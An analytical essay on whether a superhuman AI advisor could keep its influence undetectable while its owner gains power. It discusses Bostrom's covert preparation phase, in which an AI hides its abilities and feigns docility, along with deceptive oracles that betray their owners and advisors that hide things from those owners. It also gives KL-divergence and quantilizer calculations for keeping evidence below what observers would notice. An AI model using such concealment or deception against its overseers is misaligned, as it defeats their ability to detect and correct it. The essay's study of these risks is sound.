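# Whether a superhuman advisor could make its own advice undetectable

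## An AI that only gives advice, and why its owner might hide it

An AI advisor, also called an oracle, answers questions and draws up plans but takes no action itself. A person reads the answer and decides what to do with it. The idea comes from AI safety research, where it was proposed as a cautious way to use a machine far cleverer than any human while keeping it confined. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defines an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. In a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the machine has no physical manipulators, and people interact with it only by exchanging text messages.

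That literature is mostly about danger from the machine, including whether a clever enough oracle could talk its keepers into releasing it or give them a technology with a hidden flaw. The companion paper mentions in a single clause that owners might put an oracle to selfish or destructive use. This report is about that case, in which the advisor works as intended and only its owner (a person, a firm or a state) receives the advice. A rival is anyone who would respond on learning that the owner has the advisor, including competitors, foreign governments, regulators and thieves.

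An owner who keeps winning gives rivals a reason to ask why. The advisor might also avoid that suspicion by limiting itself to plans and gains that onlookers would attribute to human skill or luck. Whether it could do this depends partly on what the owner stands to lose and what rivals can see.

### Advice as a source of power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI that only gives advice could ultimately bring about almost as much as one that carries out commands. He calls the first an "oracle" and the second a "genie". Someone can ask an oracle for the easiest way to get a command done, and it can answer with step-by-step instructions or even the source code of a genie. Bostrom thinks the two differ more in the safety precautions that people can apply to them. Relying on people to carry out the advice is somewhat slower and less convenient, which he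 considers a fairly small drawback. It may be a larger one for an owner with a secret, because anyone who helps carry out the plan might reveal it.

Bostrom warns that an oracle could give its operator a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* treats the notion as relative to the holder's situation, since a technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Such an advantage may also require much more than the power to destroy, because a ruler of the world has to be safe from attack, now and later.

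Such a lead is hard to identify even in hindsight. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but Bostrom says only that it may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of his chapter, a commenter called Lumifer doubted that a few atom bombs would have been enough, given that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Daniel Kokotajlo later wrote in the same thread that an AI's takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as "strategic advisor" to one of them. In his scenario the AI ends up in charge, but outsiders would see much the same war if the human faction stayed in charge instead.

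Most owners would want to hide an advisor long before it gave them anything so large, for example if it made their investment fund or ministry reliably better than its competitors.

### What discovery would cost

Imitation is the mildest of the owner's worries. Followers copy a leader's ideas, and Bostrom notes that merely showing something can work encourages others to invent it independently. In the six technology races he lists between the superpowers of the twentieth century, the nearest follower's lag ranged from roughly one month, for putting a person into space, to roughly 60 months, for building missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Espionage and published information often helped the follower. Secrecy can lengthen these gaps considerably. Cryptographers at Britain's communications security group knew two central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before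 academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978, and China kept silk production secret for over two thousand years. A leader who is far enough ahead has less to fear from imitation, because followers may no longer understand what they want to copy.

Confiscation requires no such understanding. Bostrom lists expropriation, taxation and break-up under anti-monopoly law among the risks a leading project faces. He also expects that governments would try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff, the climb from human-level to far superhuman intelligence. Paul Christiano, commenting in KatjaGrace's thread, thought it significantly more likely that an economically dominant firm would have its productive assets taken by force than that a productive firm would start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. His judgement is informal, but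 it counts against the idea that wealth alone would protect an owner.

Bostrom thinks a powerful foreign state might try to acquire a project through espionage, kidnapping, bribery or conquest, and might destroy it if it could not acquire it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a theory of deterrence on this kind of threat. The theory, named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, holds that if one state bids for sole dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. The rivals begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to secretly tamper with the model or spoil its training. They can escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants and, at the extreme, to missile strikes.

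In their account, a rival begins to escalate when it believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. The theory is about states, and mainly about systems still under construction, so it only partly fits a private firm with a finished advisor. But escalation would still depend on what the rival believes, and a rival that doesn't know the advisor exists has no reason to begin.

### The Omega team

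Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, wrote a fictional story in which an AI's owner faces nearly all of these problems. It opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* reprints a long extract.

The Omega team, a small group inside a technology company, builds an AI called Prometheus. They keep it off the internet, give it a stored copy of much of the web to learn from, and let only messages and documents leave the main machine, for a computer they control. Their chief executive has warned them that powerful governments that found out about the project would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to shut it down or steal its code.

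The team's first venture is on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks, such as transcribing recordings, for pay. Prometheus designs narrow programs that do the tasks through accounts in the names of fictitious people. The team earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on rented computing. Its money doubles every eight hours until tasks start to run out and the team finds that it cannot earn more than about $1 million a day without drawing unwanted attention, so it stops there and looks for another business.

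The second venture is a media company with no public link to the team. It sells animated series and claims to buy most of them from independent producers in distant towns. Prometheus could by now make films with simulated actors that viewers couldn't tell from real people, but the team sticks to animation to avoid giving itself away. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month. After three months it is over $100 million a day, a hundred times the earlier ceiling, and people begin to speculate that the company has strong AI, meaning a machine with humanlike general intelligence. The team responds with spokespeople, human screenwriters hired as a front, and a disinformation campaign that Tegmark describes as "fairly successful".

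The team then moves into technology. It hires scientists and engineers in many places and gives them research reports by Prometheus, which it passes off as the work of colleagues at other sites. Progress depends on how fast people can understand the reports and build what they describe. New firms around the world, all owned by the team through shell companies and other intermediaries, bring out better batteries, cheaper solar panels and new drugs. The Omegas come to see Prometheus as "the perfect oracle", with a brilliant answer to everything they ask. The public notices the boom but doesn't realize that the firms have a common owner. Investment firms find that trading algorithms that used to work now do worse than simple index funds, as though someone were always anticipating their trades. In the end, an alliance that the Omegas control governs the planet.

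The story isn't evidence of what would happen, because Tegmark chose the figures and decided that the disinformation would work and that no member of the team would defect. Prometheus also does more than advise, since it makes the films itself and writes software that runs in the outside world. Its overnight self-improvement and the politics of the ending are irrelevant to whether advice can stay hidden.

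The team's earnings are what draw suspicion. To stay unnoticed, the team limits itself to $1 million a day and gives up whatever more it could have earned there. Once it lets a single business grow a hundredfold beyond that, people become suspicious within months, despite the cover story and the care over actors. The investment firms are a different case, because they can tell that somebody is beating them but have no idea who it is.

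### What a rival could notice

*Process evidence* is any sign of superhuman help in the decisions or the resulting work. Flawless simulated actors would have been process evidence, as would a business plan that no human strategist could plausibly have thought of. *Outcome evidence* comes from how often or how much the owner wins, such as $100 million a day from a three-month-old company, or a market where everyone else's methods fail at once. A rival may also find physical and human traces of the advisor, such as chips, power consumption, buildings, and staff who may reveal what they know.

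Opinions have shifted on how much an AI project's traces reveal. In 2014, Bostrom thought AI research was difficult to monitor because it required only a personal computer. He conceded that most capable researchers would leave a trail of papers and conference talks, but he thought a project that was secret from the outset could pass for ordinary software development unless skilled analysts read its code. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an industry in which capability follows computing power, most of which sits in large datacentres that satellites can easily spot. They also hold that a state needs only a single unpatched flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program, to spy on most AI companies. Their description clearly fits the way leading systems are built today better than Bostrom's does.

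Still, a rival who finds a datacentre can't yet tell whether it runs an advisor. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want inspections so that states can distinguish a threatening project from a datacentre that merely runs consumer services, and there would be little need for inspections if states could tell from outside. The people involved are harder to control than the other traces an advisor leaves. Bostrom points out that an AI has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe, but its owner probably does for as long as humans carry out the advice.

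Only process and outcome evidence depend on the content of the advice. The advisor can change what a rival sees by choosing a plainer plan or a smaller win. It can also suggest whom to trust with the secret, but its chips draw power whatever answer they compute, and engineers who have worked on the machine know it exists. A single defector could reveal the advisor even if it controls perfectly how its plans look.

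To read process or outcome evidence, a rival needs something to compare it with. Take a mathematics teacher who suspects that a boy's older sister is doing his homework. She starts from what pupils of his age normally hand in. That is her *baseline*; in the case of the advisor, the baseline is what an observer expects able humans to do and achieve without one. Twenty perfect sheets in a row would be outcome evidence. A solution by a method that the school teaches two years later would be process evidence. (The sister's handwriting would be a plain physical trace.)

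The teacher must then decide how odd the homework has to be before she says anything. If she speaks up over slight oddities, she will sometimes accuse a boy who has simply worked hard (a *false alarm*). If she waits for overwhelming proof, she will miss a sister who leaves in a few mistakes (a *missed detection*). With the same homework as evidence, she can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Better evidence would help with both, and she might get some by asking the boy to solve a problem at the blackboard.

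The world has many gifted or lucky winners and presumably very few hidden advisors, so a rival who acted on every remarkable run of success would mostly target innocent people. The owner can therefore leave a little evidence in plain view, as long as it stays below the level at which a rival would act. That level depends on the rival. A competitor who needs proof for a court will let a lot pass, but a state that thinks its survival is in question, as in the theory of Hendrycks and colleagues, may act on weaker evidence and accept many false alarms.

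## The argument that the advisor can hide its own influence, premise by premise

The case for a self-concealing advisor is that it could keep the evidence too weak for rivals to act on, for years, while the owner's gains add up. It has five premises:

1. The advisor can predict what observers will find normal.
2. Some plans are far better than human plans and still believable as human work.
3. The owner can divide the wins among *channels* (the firms, markets, people or fields through which the owner acts) that nobody adds up.
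4. Rivals act only on strong evidence.
5. The gains that remain accumulate to a decisive strategic advantage before the secret gets out or the lead runs out.

If all five hold, the owner can gain a decisive advantage before any rival learns of the advisor.

The *plausibility constraint* requires plans and results to stay within what the baseline makes believable. The *surviving advantage* is what an owner still gains while obeying it. A tighter constraint leaves rivals with weaker evidence, so the advisor doesn't have to predict them as precisely, but it also leaves the owner with less advantage to accumulate. The argument therefore works only if all five premises are true at the same level of constraint. An owner who just wants to get rich needs much less than this, and doesn't need premise 5 at all.

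Each premise could fail. The advisor could not predict what looks normal if observers judged by standards it could not learn, or if the people carrying out its plans kept changing how those plans looked. Plans could not be both superhuman and believable if their value came from steps that no person would have thought of. Dividing the wins across channels would fail if an institution such as a bank, a tax office or an intelligence agency already saw several channels together. Some rivals, such as a frightened state or anyone who can investigate cheaply, might also act on weak evidence.

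Premise 5 fails if believable gains grow too slowly. Bostrom gives an example in which a six-month lead is decisive. An AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A competitor that started six months later is still three months away from driving most of its own improvement when the leader finishes. The leader uses the gap to disable the competition. An owner who used it to make modest, believable profits might have gained little by the time the competitor caught up.

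Physical products bring further delays. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the EA Forum, lists repeated redesign, parts that may be hard to get, customer trials, regulatory approval and sales. It also assumes that the first human-level AI would have competitors fairly soon.

### From a rogue AI to an owner's advisor

The idea that a superintelligence would hide while it grew stronger comes from writing about AIs that turn against their makers. Bostrom's takeover scenario in *Superintelligence* has four phases. In the first, researchers build an AI that can improve itself. In the second, it becomes better at AI design than they are and improves very quickly. In the third, the *covert preparation phase*, it works out a long-term plan and may conceal its abilities from the programmers to avoid setting off alarms. It may also pretend to be docile, raise money legally or illegally,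 and persuade people to act for it. Bostrom thinks one pliable accomplice would probably be enough to complete this phase. In the fourth, the AI is strong enough not to need secrecy and acts in the open.

He doesn't argue at length that the hiding would succeed. He stipulates that the AI would avoid any plan that people today could see was bound to fail, and he gives it strategic planning as a "superpower". *Superintelligence 8*, a later post in the online reading group on his book, explains that he counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Almost by definition, an AI like that could predict what observers find normal. An advisor that only answers better than any one human may not be able to, because its rivals can pool many people and machines.

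Bostrom also mentions quieter routes to power, such as subtly manipulating financial markets or biasing the flow of information, but he suspects they might be needlessly slow for a machine able to build its own infrastructure. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, thinks a hostile AI might accept the delay, gathering resources, knowledge and influence for years or decades before doing anything openly hostile. His argument relies partly on the AI being possibly immortal, whereas a human owner ages and a firm or government would have to pass the secret to successive leaders.

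In other respects the owner's advisor has an easier task than a rogue AI. Sotala (2018) observes in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that an AI trying to break free may struggle to acquire resources, because it has to do so either under its creators' constant supervision or while evading them. He adds that the creators might release it voluntarily, or even put it in charge of a major corporation. An advisor does not need to escape, because its owner already has money, staff and legal standing.

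People also disagree about whether superhuman advice would give a decisive advantage even if it didn't have to be hidden. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing humans to a human facing a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse. If Davis is right, premise 5 could fail no matter how well the advisor hides its influence.

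Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* argued over an AI that only trades. One worried that if it worked inside an accepted institution like a hedge fund, it might be impossible to stop before it was too late. Another replied that the world would permanently shut the stock markets rather than let a single actor dominate them that much. This reply assumes that people could tell there was a single actor, which an owner with many channels would try to prevent.

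An advantage that falls short of decisive might still be dangerous. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from a *major* one, which he defines as enough capability to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A hidden owner could presumably gain a major advantage sooner than a decisive one, though it would not be enough to rule.

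The AI in Bostrom's scenario hides from its builders without being asked. An owner's advisor would mainly hide from outsiders, usually at the owner's request, but it might also do so unasked. An advisor told only to make its owner win could work out that conspicuous plans get copied or provoke confiscation, and begin to propose inconspicuous ones. Rivals would see the same thing whether or not the owner had asked for concealment. But an owner who hadn't asked might not realize that caution had shaped the advice, and so would not know to ask for more caution or less. An advisor could also choose its words to hide something from the owner. All of these kinds of concealment require a good model of what people find normal.

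### Learning what looks normal

Chess shows that general cleverness doesn't supply that model. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. It beat Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, without losing any of their 100 games, and its style seemed alien to human players. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) points out that whether a move "superficially looks good" depends on how humans see the board. A program can learn that only by playing people or studying their games, not by playing itself. The paper mentions a customised version of AlphaZero that predicts human moves and has had some success predicting when a player is about to make a significant mistake.

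Premise 1 is therefore quite plausible wherever people have left a large record of ordinary behaviour. An advisor could learn what able humans do by studying their business plans, investments and scientific papers. It would find much less about how observers become suspicious. Fraud investigators and intelligence services keep many of their methods secret, and someone who checks the owner's results and finds nothing odd has no reason to record it.

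What counts as normal also changes. Miller and colleagues expect AlphaZero to seem less alien as human players pick up its style, and they report anecdotally that top players already push the pawn on the edge of the board more often. If competitors copied the owner of a hidden advisor, the advisor's habits would likewise become ordinary and harder to detect, but the copying would also shrink the owner's lead.

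When feedback is scarce, a predictor can be accurate in the cases where it gets feedback and wrong in the others, as an experiment in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a "counterfactual oracle", which is rewarded for accuracy only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. They trained a small neural network as such an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned a fixed amount. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 unseen earned 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for the predictions nobody read, but not for the ones people read.

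Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately withheld that feedback as a safety measure, and they were not writing about detection. Anyone who knew the 70% and the 60% could have correctly predicted 10.5 for that company, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. So an oracle can in principle make accurate predictions about people who react to its advice, as long as it knows how they react. But a hidden advisor would seldom see how rivals react to the owner's success. Their silence might mean that they suspect nothing, or that an investigator is still collecting evidence. An accusation would reveal their suspicion, but too late to be of much use.

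A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* describes a more basic limit. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow into large ones, a predictor with finite precision knows essentially nothing beyond a certain time horizon. The commenter adds that, with good enough measurements and models, someone who can influence the system even slightly could largely control it for as long as they liked. An advisor might similarly correct its plans as news came in. But it would have to make those corrections through people, who act slowly and sometimes misunderstand, and rivals could observe each one. The chaos objection is weaker against premise 1 than it first appears, because what a profession regards as normal usually changes more slowly than daily events.

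### What clever advice cannot remove

Even if the advisor's plan looks entirely human on paper, the people who carry it out can make it look odd. Suppose the advisor tells a fund to buy shares in a mining company over six weeks, as a patient investor might, but a nervous trader buys them all on the first morning. When a colleague asks him why, he repeats phrases he doesn't understand. The advisor can allow for some clumsiness, which may even make the work look more human, and it can explain its reasoning to the people who will have to defend it. But an investigator can still ask questions that nobody prepared for.

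An advisor's makers leave traces before it gives any advice, because they have to hire engineers, buy chips and arrange for electricity. Later advice might keep new traces small, for example by recommending a smaller staff, but it can't remove the invoices from a supplier's files or change what former employees remember. Bostrom notes that investigators could find capable researchers by mapping who communicates with whom. He also thinks it would be easier to track the leading project than to police all AI work, because a state could concentrate on the few best-funded groups.

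The chance of keeping the secret falls sharply as more people know it. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5% chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that nobody has talked after *t* years is 0.995 raised to the power *n* × *t*. Over ten years, that is about 74% for six people and less than 1% for a hundred. The 0.5% rate is invented, and real leaks are not independent, since one resignation may prompt another.

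A project can employ many people even if few of them understand it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but Bostrom notes that the vast majority were construction workers or building operators. But he expects that routine use of reliable lie detection by states would make secret projects much easier to uncover.

A defector also needs someone to believe the story. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence was close. He did not rule out a total intelligence failure. Far fewer officials would dismiss the defector's story today.

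### The price of a safety margin

The owner has a reasonable reply to the doubts about prediction and execution. If the owner asks for plans that stay well inside the normal range, the advisor doesn't need to know exactly where suspicion begins, because small errors wouldn't arouse it.

An owner who leaves such margins earns less money and takes longer to earn it. Suppose good funds ordinarily earn 8% a year, and rivals would start asking questions about one that earned more than 20%. An owner who knew this could earn 20% a year and multiply the starting capital about 38 times in twenty years. If the advisor can only narrow the limit to between 14% and 26%, a cautious owner settles for 14% and ends up with about 14 times the starting capital.

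That is still roughly three times what an ordinary good fund would have made. But the owner would now need almost 28 years to reach the 38-fold gain, and would have to keep the secret for that long. At the leak rate assumed above, a secret known to six people has about a 55% chance of lasting twenty years and a 43% chance of lasting twenty-eight.

A margin also protects the owner only against the kinds of scrutiny the advisor has anticipated. Modest profits don't hide the timing of trades from an investigator who examines it, and an engineer will still remember what he built. Premise 1 is most believable for a patient owner who has very few staff, works in a field where human work is well documented, and can give up a large part of the gain. Those conditions make premise 5 harder to satisfy.

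### What the owner cannot check

An advisor that can make a plan look sensible to outsiders can make it look sensible to its owner too. Suppose the owner asks for a plan in which every step has an innocent explanation, and the advisor recommends buying a small shipping firm. The advisor says that outsiders will see a dull investment, while the owner will get early information about world trade. The owner can judge whether outsiders would believe the public explanation, but will find it much harder to judge whether the private one is true or complete. A step with no obvious purpose would normally be a warning, but this owner has asked for such steps.

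Miller and colleagues propose using chess to study a similar difficulty. A player gets advice from an oracle that is far stronger than either player. The oracle is either friendly and tries to help the player win, or deceptive and tries to make the player lose. The player knows the probability of each kind but not which kind it has. All the participants would be AIs during training, and humans could take the player's place afterwards. To test whether the advice makes a difference, the player could choose a move before hearing the oracle, then either keep it or switch to one the oracle suggests.

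The proposal has no experimental results. Its opponent would train without any knowledge of oracles, partly to keep the game theory simple, so the proposal is relevant to whether an owner can trust an advisor but has little bearing on whether a rival could detect one.

A player would stop listening to an oracle that recommended blunders, so a deceptive oracle has to steer the game towards positions where a move looks good but turns out badly several moves later. This is risky, since the player may see the flaw in time, and good moves offered to win trust may leave the player with a position they can win without further help. A friendly oracle may also need to recommend moves that look strong as well as being strong, because the best move can look bizarre to a human. The player then gets good-looking moves from either oracle, and, as Miller and colleagues observe, the deceptive one can say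 anything that the friendly one can.

Following an oracle that is probably hostile can still be rational. If a prize is behind one of *N* doors and only the oracle knows which, a guess succeeds with probability 1/*N*. Following the oracle is better whenever the chance that it is friendly exceeds 1/*N*. With a hundred doors, a 2% chance is enough. An owner who can't evaluate the advice, and who expects to lose without it, might reason the same way. The calculation assumes that there is nothing harmful behind the wrong doors.

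In another of their games, Miller and colleagues put a great prize behind one door, a small prize behind another and nothing behind the rest. The player opens two doors, and the oracle suggests one before each choice. If friendly oracles aren't too rare, a friendly one can prove it is friendly by pointing to the great prize first, because a deceptive one would never reveal the great prize just to mislead the player about the small one. Game theorists call this a *separating equilibrium*, because the player can tell the two types apart by their behavior, and call it a *pooling equilibrium* when the player can't.

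In the paper's next version of the game, one door also hides a trap. It goes off only if the player opens that door second, and it does far more harm than the great prize does good. A deceptive oracle would now let the player win the prize to be trusted with the second choice, so good advice at the start no longer shows that the oracle is honest. An owner working towards a decisive advantage is in much the same position as this player. The early wins matter little compared with the last step, so a disloyal advisor could deliver every one of them and still gain by betraying the owner then.

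Bostrom suggests several ways people could use an oracle they don't trust. They can ask for answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. They can verify a random sample of its answers, although a deceptive oracle may be truthful only where it expects they could check. They can put the same question to several slightly different oracles that can't communicate, and accept an answer only if all of them give it, because there are many possible false answers and the oracles may not choose the same one.

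These methods work best when the owner wants a fact. A request for a believable plan has many good answers, so honest advisors would often disagree, and the owner would learn little from their disagreement. No one can verify a ten-year business strategy in advance the way they can verify a proof.

Checking each piece of advice separately may not be enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that two oracles could give answers that are safe on their own but dangerous together. In their example, users who trust only messages of up to five bits ask two oracles for five bits each, and receive a ten-bit message they would not have accepted from either. An owner might likewise approve a dozen sensible-looking acquisitions without seeing their combined effect. Dividing the wins among channels makes this more likely, because each member of the owner's staff sees only one part of the plan. The owner could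 show experts the whole plan and ask them to look for a hidden purpose, but each additional expert might leak it.

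## How good a plan can be and still look human

Premise 2 is that some plans are far better than human plans and still believable as human work. "Believable" could mean three things. A plan is *conceivable* if a human could have thought of it, *ordinary* if humans think of it reasonably often, and *explicable* if it makes sense once somebody explains it. A plan can easily have one of these properties and lack another.

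### Conceivable, ordinary or explicable

Some ideas are hard to find but easy to understand. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, gives an example from Google DeepMind, the AI company he runs. In a test at Imperial College London, its "AI co-scientist" analysed decades of literature and arrived at the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers had already spent years developing and testing in experiments. People could therefore conceive of the idea, and at least specialists could understand it, but it wasn't ordinary, or it would not have taken them years. Someone who had secretly got it from an advisor would have looked like a gifted biologist.

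Move 37 is a harder case. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo won 4–1 at the board game Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators took it for a mistake. Hassabis says that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous October, as saying that no experienced human player would ever have played the move.

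If Fan Hui is right, AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was barely conceivable to a human, although nobody can prove that a thought is beyond every human. It certainly wasn't ordinary, because AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it. Players have since studied the move at length, but a player who had secretly got it from an advisor could hardly have explained it to the commentators that afternoon.

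However, Lee's move 78 won him the fourth game, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives it the same one in 10,000 chance. A rival who attributed every move that rare to a machine would have wrongly accused Lee of using one. A rare choice is evidence of an advisor only if an advisor would make it more often than a human would.

Conceivability hardly limits the advisor, since almost any plan people can follow would pass. Explicability matters once an investigator starts asking questions, but people can find good reasons for a choice after making it, and the advisor could help them. Ordinariness is easier to measure, because a rival can compare a plan with what other people do in the same position.

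### The evidence that a better plan leaves

Suppose capable humans facing a decision would come up with plan x with probability P(x). Let V(x) be the plan's expected value, as judged by the advisor. The advisor picks plan x with probability Q(x) and wants to maximize the average of V(x) while keeping Q close to P.

A standard measure of closeness is the *KL divergence* (for the statisticians Kullback and Leibler):

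KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)]

The ratio Q(x)/P(x) is the probability that the advisor would pick plan x divided by the probability that humans would. The sum averages the logarithm of that ratio over the plans the advisor picks. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) interprets the divergence as how much evidence an observer should expect to get that the choices came from Q, when they did. The divergence is zero if the advisor chooses exactly as humans do, and infinite if it sometimes picks a plan that no human would.

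For example, suppose a rival thinks one fund in a million has an advisor, and then sees a fund follow a plan that an advisor would be 100 times as likely to choose as a human would be. That is about 4.6 nats of evidence (the natural logarithm of 100). The rival should now think the chance that this fund has an advisor is about one in 10,000, which is still very low.

The divergence is also the most evidence a rival can expect to get from the plan. To get all of it, the rival would need to know P and be able to judge the plan's quality before seeing the results. A rival who can't tell an excellent plan from an average one gets no evidence from seeing an excellent one.

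How much value can the advisor add if the divergence must not exceed some limit e? Researchers who train language models face the same problem when they want a model to earn a higher score without drifting far from its original behaviour. The solution makes each plan more likely by a factor that grows exponentially with its value:

Qₜ(x) = P(x) exp(V(x)/t) / Z

Here Z is the sum of P(x) exp(V(x)/t) over all plans, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A large t keeps the advisor close to human habits, and a small t concentrates its choices on the best plans. Putting this formula into the definition of the divergence and rearranging gives, for any Q at all:

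average V under Q = t log Z + t KL(Q‖P) − t KL(Q‖Qₜ)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the result in essentially this way. The middle term is at most t times e. The last term is zero when Q equals Qₜ and otherwise reduces the total, because a KL divergence is never negative. So if the advisor sets t so that the divergence of Qₜ is exactly e, no other way of choosing within the limit does better.

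The formula becomes very simple if the values of human plans follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation s. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(V/t) moves it up by s²/t and leaves its width unchanged. The divergence between two bell curves of the same width, with averages g apart, is g²/(2s²). Setting that equal to e gives the advisor's gain:

g = s √(2e)

Half a nat of evidence therefore allows a gain of one standard deviation, 2 nats allow two, and 4.5 nats allow three. Small improvements leave hardly any evidence, but an advisor must leave four times as much to double its gain.

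The gain is also proportional to s, the spread in the quality of human plans, so an advisor that stays close to those plans can add little where able people's plans are all about equally good. Suppose able managers' plans for a fund have expected returns that average 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. At 2 nats, the advisor could raise the expected return to 14%. If the standard deviation were 1 point, it could reach only 10%. The spread in actual returns would be a poor guide to s, because much of it comes from luck after the managers have made their plans.

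### Picking from the best human plans

An advisor can get most of this gain with a cruder method, which AI researchers call *best-of-n sampling*. It writes 100 plans that able humans might have written and recommends the best one. If the plans' values are normally distributed, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, with a divergence of about 3.6 nats.

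The second number comes from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Many papers treated it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when each plan is so rare that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the n, but it can be far too high when there are few options. With two options that humans choose equally often, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n is. This is useful to an owner whose important decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to buy a company. If able people would split evenly, the advisor can give the right answer every time while adding at most 0.7 nats of divergence per decision.

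Another method is to draw a plan at random from the best 1% of human plans, which gives an average gain of about 2.7 standard deviations. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the divergence for any such set as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a human plan falls in it. For the best 1%, that is 4.6 nats. The table compares the gains from both methods with the largest gain possible at the same divergence, assuming normally distributed values.

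| Method | Average gain | Divergence | Best possible gain at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.5 s | 1.4 nats | 1.7 s |
| Best 10% | 1.8 s | 2.3 nats | 2.1 s |
| Best of 100 | 2.5 s | 3.6 nats | 2.7 s |
| Best 1% | 2.7 s | 4.6 nats | 3.0 s |
| Best of 60,000 | 4.3 s | 10.0 nats | 4.5 s |

Going from 100 plans to 60,000 adds less than two standard deviations, but the 2.5 gained from 100 plans may already be plenty in a contest. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n draws beats one ordinary draw with probability at most n/(n + 1), which is 99% for n = 100. Against 100 able competitors with one plan each, the owner would have the best plan half the time, because the best of 200 draws from the same distribution is as likely to be among the advisor's 100 as among the competitors'. An ordinary entrant facing the same competitors would have the best plan about once in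 a hundred contests. Even if the plans looked human, someone who counted the owner's wins could notice the advantage.

Drawing at random from the best plans is an established proposal in AI safety, where it serves a different purpose. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, calls an agent that does this a *quantilizer* in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A 0.01-quantilizer ranks the actions a human might take by how useful they are and picks one at random from the top 1%. Taylor worried that a machine told to maximise something, such as profit on the stock market, would find a bizarre plan with terrible side effects that its designers hadn't thought to forbid. She proved that the expected cost of relying on a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that of relying on the human distribution.

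Her bound also applies to detection, if the "cost" is the chance that a rival's test flags the plan. No plan is more than 100 times as likely to come from the quantilizer as from a human, so any test that flags one human plan in 10,000 can flag at most one in 100 of the quantilizer's plans. The exponential formula gives no such guarantee. At the same 4.6 nats, its average gain is higher, but about one in 40 of its plans would be at least five standard deviations above the human average. Such a plan is at least 39,000 times as likely to come from the advisor as from a human.

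The better method therefore depends on how rivals work. Owners should prefer the exponential formula if they fear that evidence will build up slowly, and the quantilizer if they fear that a single astonishing plan will start an investigation. As *When to use quantilization* explains, Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected value when there is a cap on how much more likely any single action may become.

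The calculations so far treat the whole plan as one choice. If a plan has ten steps, and the advisor picks each step from the best 1%, the divergence is ten times as large, about 46 nats. A rival who could judge every step would have overwhelming evidence. The advisor does better by choosing among complete plans in which most steps are unremarkable. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which is a drawback for an owner who wants advice every week.

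### Situations with no precedent

Rivals can only estimate P from examples of human behaviour, so they can't rule out many plans in an unfamiliar situation. At the start of a war or in a new industry, for example, they have seen too little to say which plans are normal.

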